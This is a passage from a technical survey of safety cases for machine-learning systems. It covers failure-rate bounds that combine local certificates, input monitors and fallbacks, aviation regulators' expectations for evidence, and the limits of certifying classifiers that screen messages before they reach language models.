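- u is the share of inputs that fall in a certified cell but have a different correct label from its center;
- m is the share that lie outside the certified cells but get past the monitor;
- s is the share that the monitor rejects;
- f is the share of rejected inputs for which the fallback fails.

The certificate adds no term to the bound because it proves that the model never changes its answer within a cell. With u = 0.0001, m = 0.001, s = 0.05 and f = 0.01, the bound is 0.0001 + 0.001 + 0.0005 = 0.0016. Most of this comes from the monitor, and certifying the same cells with a better verifier would not lower it.

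| Link in the argument | Usual evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer is the same throughout each cell | A verifier run on the deployed model | Proved, if the verifier and the arithmetic are sound |
| The label at the center is right | A person's judgment | Checked, with some human error |
| The correct label is the same throughout each cell | The distance between classes in the collected data | Assumed |
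| The stated shares apply in deployment | Data from actual use | Estimated for the past, assumed for the future |
| The monitor rejects inputs outside the cells | Tests on unfamiliar inputs, or an exact distance check | Estimated with tests, proved with an exact check |
| The fallback is safe | Tests, or a proof about a physical model | Estimated, or proved for the model |
| Correct outputs keep the whole system safe | A closed-loop proof or simulation | Proved for a modeled system, or estimated |

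An exact distance check would make m zero, since a program can easily calculate whether an input lies in a certified cell. But almost no new camera image would pass, because even a tiny movement of the camera usually changes some pixels by more than the certified radius. The share s would then be close to 1, and the system would depend almost entirely on its fallback. A monitor that compares activation patterns accepts many more inputs, including some outside the certified cells. For a controller with five input variables, cells can cover the whole permitted range, so both m and s can be zero.

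The bound also changes with the operational profile. If 1% of deployment inputs come from conditions missing from the original measurements, the worst case rises from 0.0016 to about 0.0116. Bounds based on the size of a shift can be tighter, but they require a limit on how quickly the correct answer changes.

A low failure rate per input may still be unacceptable over time. At a rate of 0.0016 failures per image, a model that processes 10 camera images per second would fail about once a minute. Consecutive images are similar, so the failures would probably come in clusters, and several wrong answers in a row can be more dangerous than the same number spread over an hour. For this reason, Dong and colleagues count only the first image in which each object appears as a new input. This lets them treat inputs as independent, but they need a separate argument about what happens while the object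 stays in view.

Direct testing avoids many of these links. If a model makes no errors on about 30,000 labeled inputs drawn at random from actual use, its failure rate is below 0.01% with 95% confidence. This bound requires correct labels and an unchanged operational profile, but no assumptions about cells or distances between classes. Local certificates add the most when someone might search for bad inputs near familiar ones, because random testing can easily miss those.

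### Guidance from regulators

Aviation regulators are beginning to set out what evidence they expect. Christensen and colleagues summarize a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which adds stages for training and checking a model to the usual development process. It asks applicants for

- a numerical limit on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs;
- verification against a formal specification of what the model should do;
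- evidence that the model is stable throughout its operational design domain, including rare and extreme cases.

Local certificates contribute to the third item, but only for the parts of the domain they cover. The second item requires correct behavior as well as stability, as in the ACAS Xu properties. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA does not consider statistical testing sufficient on its own, because no finite test set can establish correctness across a large input space.

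Some machine-learning systems can already meet conventional aviation standards at moderate levels of risk. Christensen and colleagues cite a classifier for runway signs that is compatible with requirements up to level C, the middle of five levels. More critical systems need new methods, and a joint European and American group is preparing a standard for them, AS6983. Christensen and colleagues also cite a review that concludes that formal verification, runtime monitoring and restrictions on a system's design each meet only some of the requirements.

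A safety case also needs a target for the failure rate, because without one nobody can say whether an estimated rate of 0.05% is low enough. British regulators often ask for risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, while French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. Dong and colleagues propose comparing their underwater vehicle with human divers and remote operators, but note that there may be too little data on how often people fail at this work.

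### Certificates for language systems

Researchers have also applied verifiers to small classifiers that can screen messages before they reach a larger language model. The 2024 verification competition included two such tasks, one about whether a chatbot discloses that it is not human and one about harmful medical advice. The classifier receives each sentence as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The verifier has to prove that the classifier gives every point in a box of embeddings the same label, such as "medical question".

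The certificate is useful to the extent that the box contains the ways people might phrase such a question. The box may exclude a new wording of the question or include a sentence with a different meaning. Certificates for images have the same problems.

Even if a screening classifier were perfect, its certificate would not apply to the larger model's answers, so a safety case would need separate evidence about them. Attention layers make local proofs hard to obtain for large language models, and Golden's linear maps don't replace those proofs because each map is valid for only one text.
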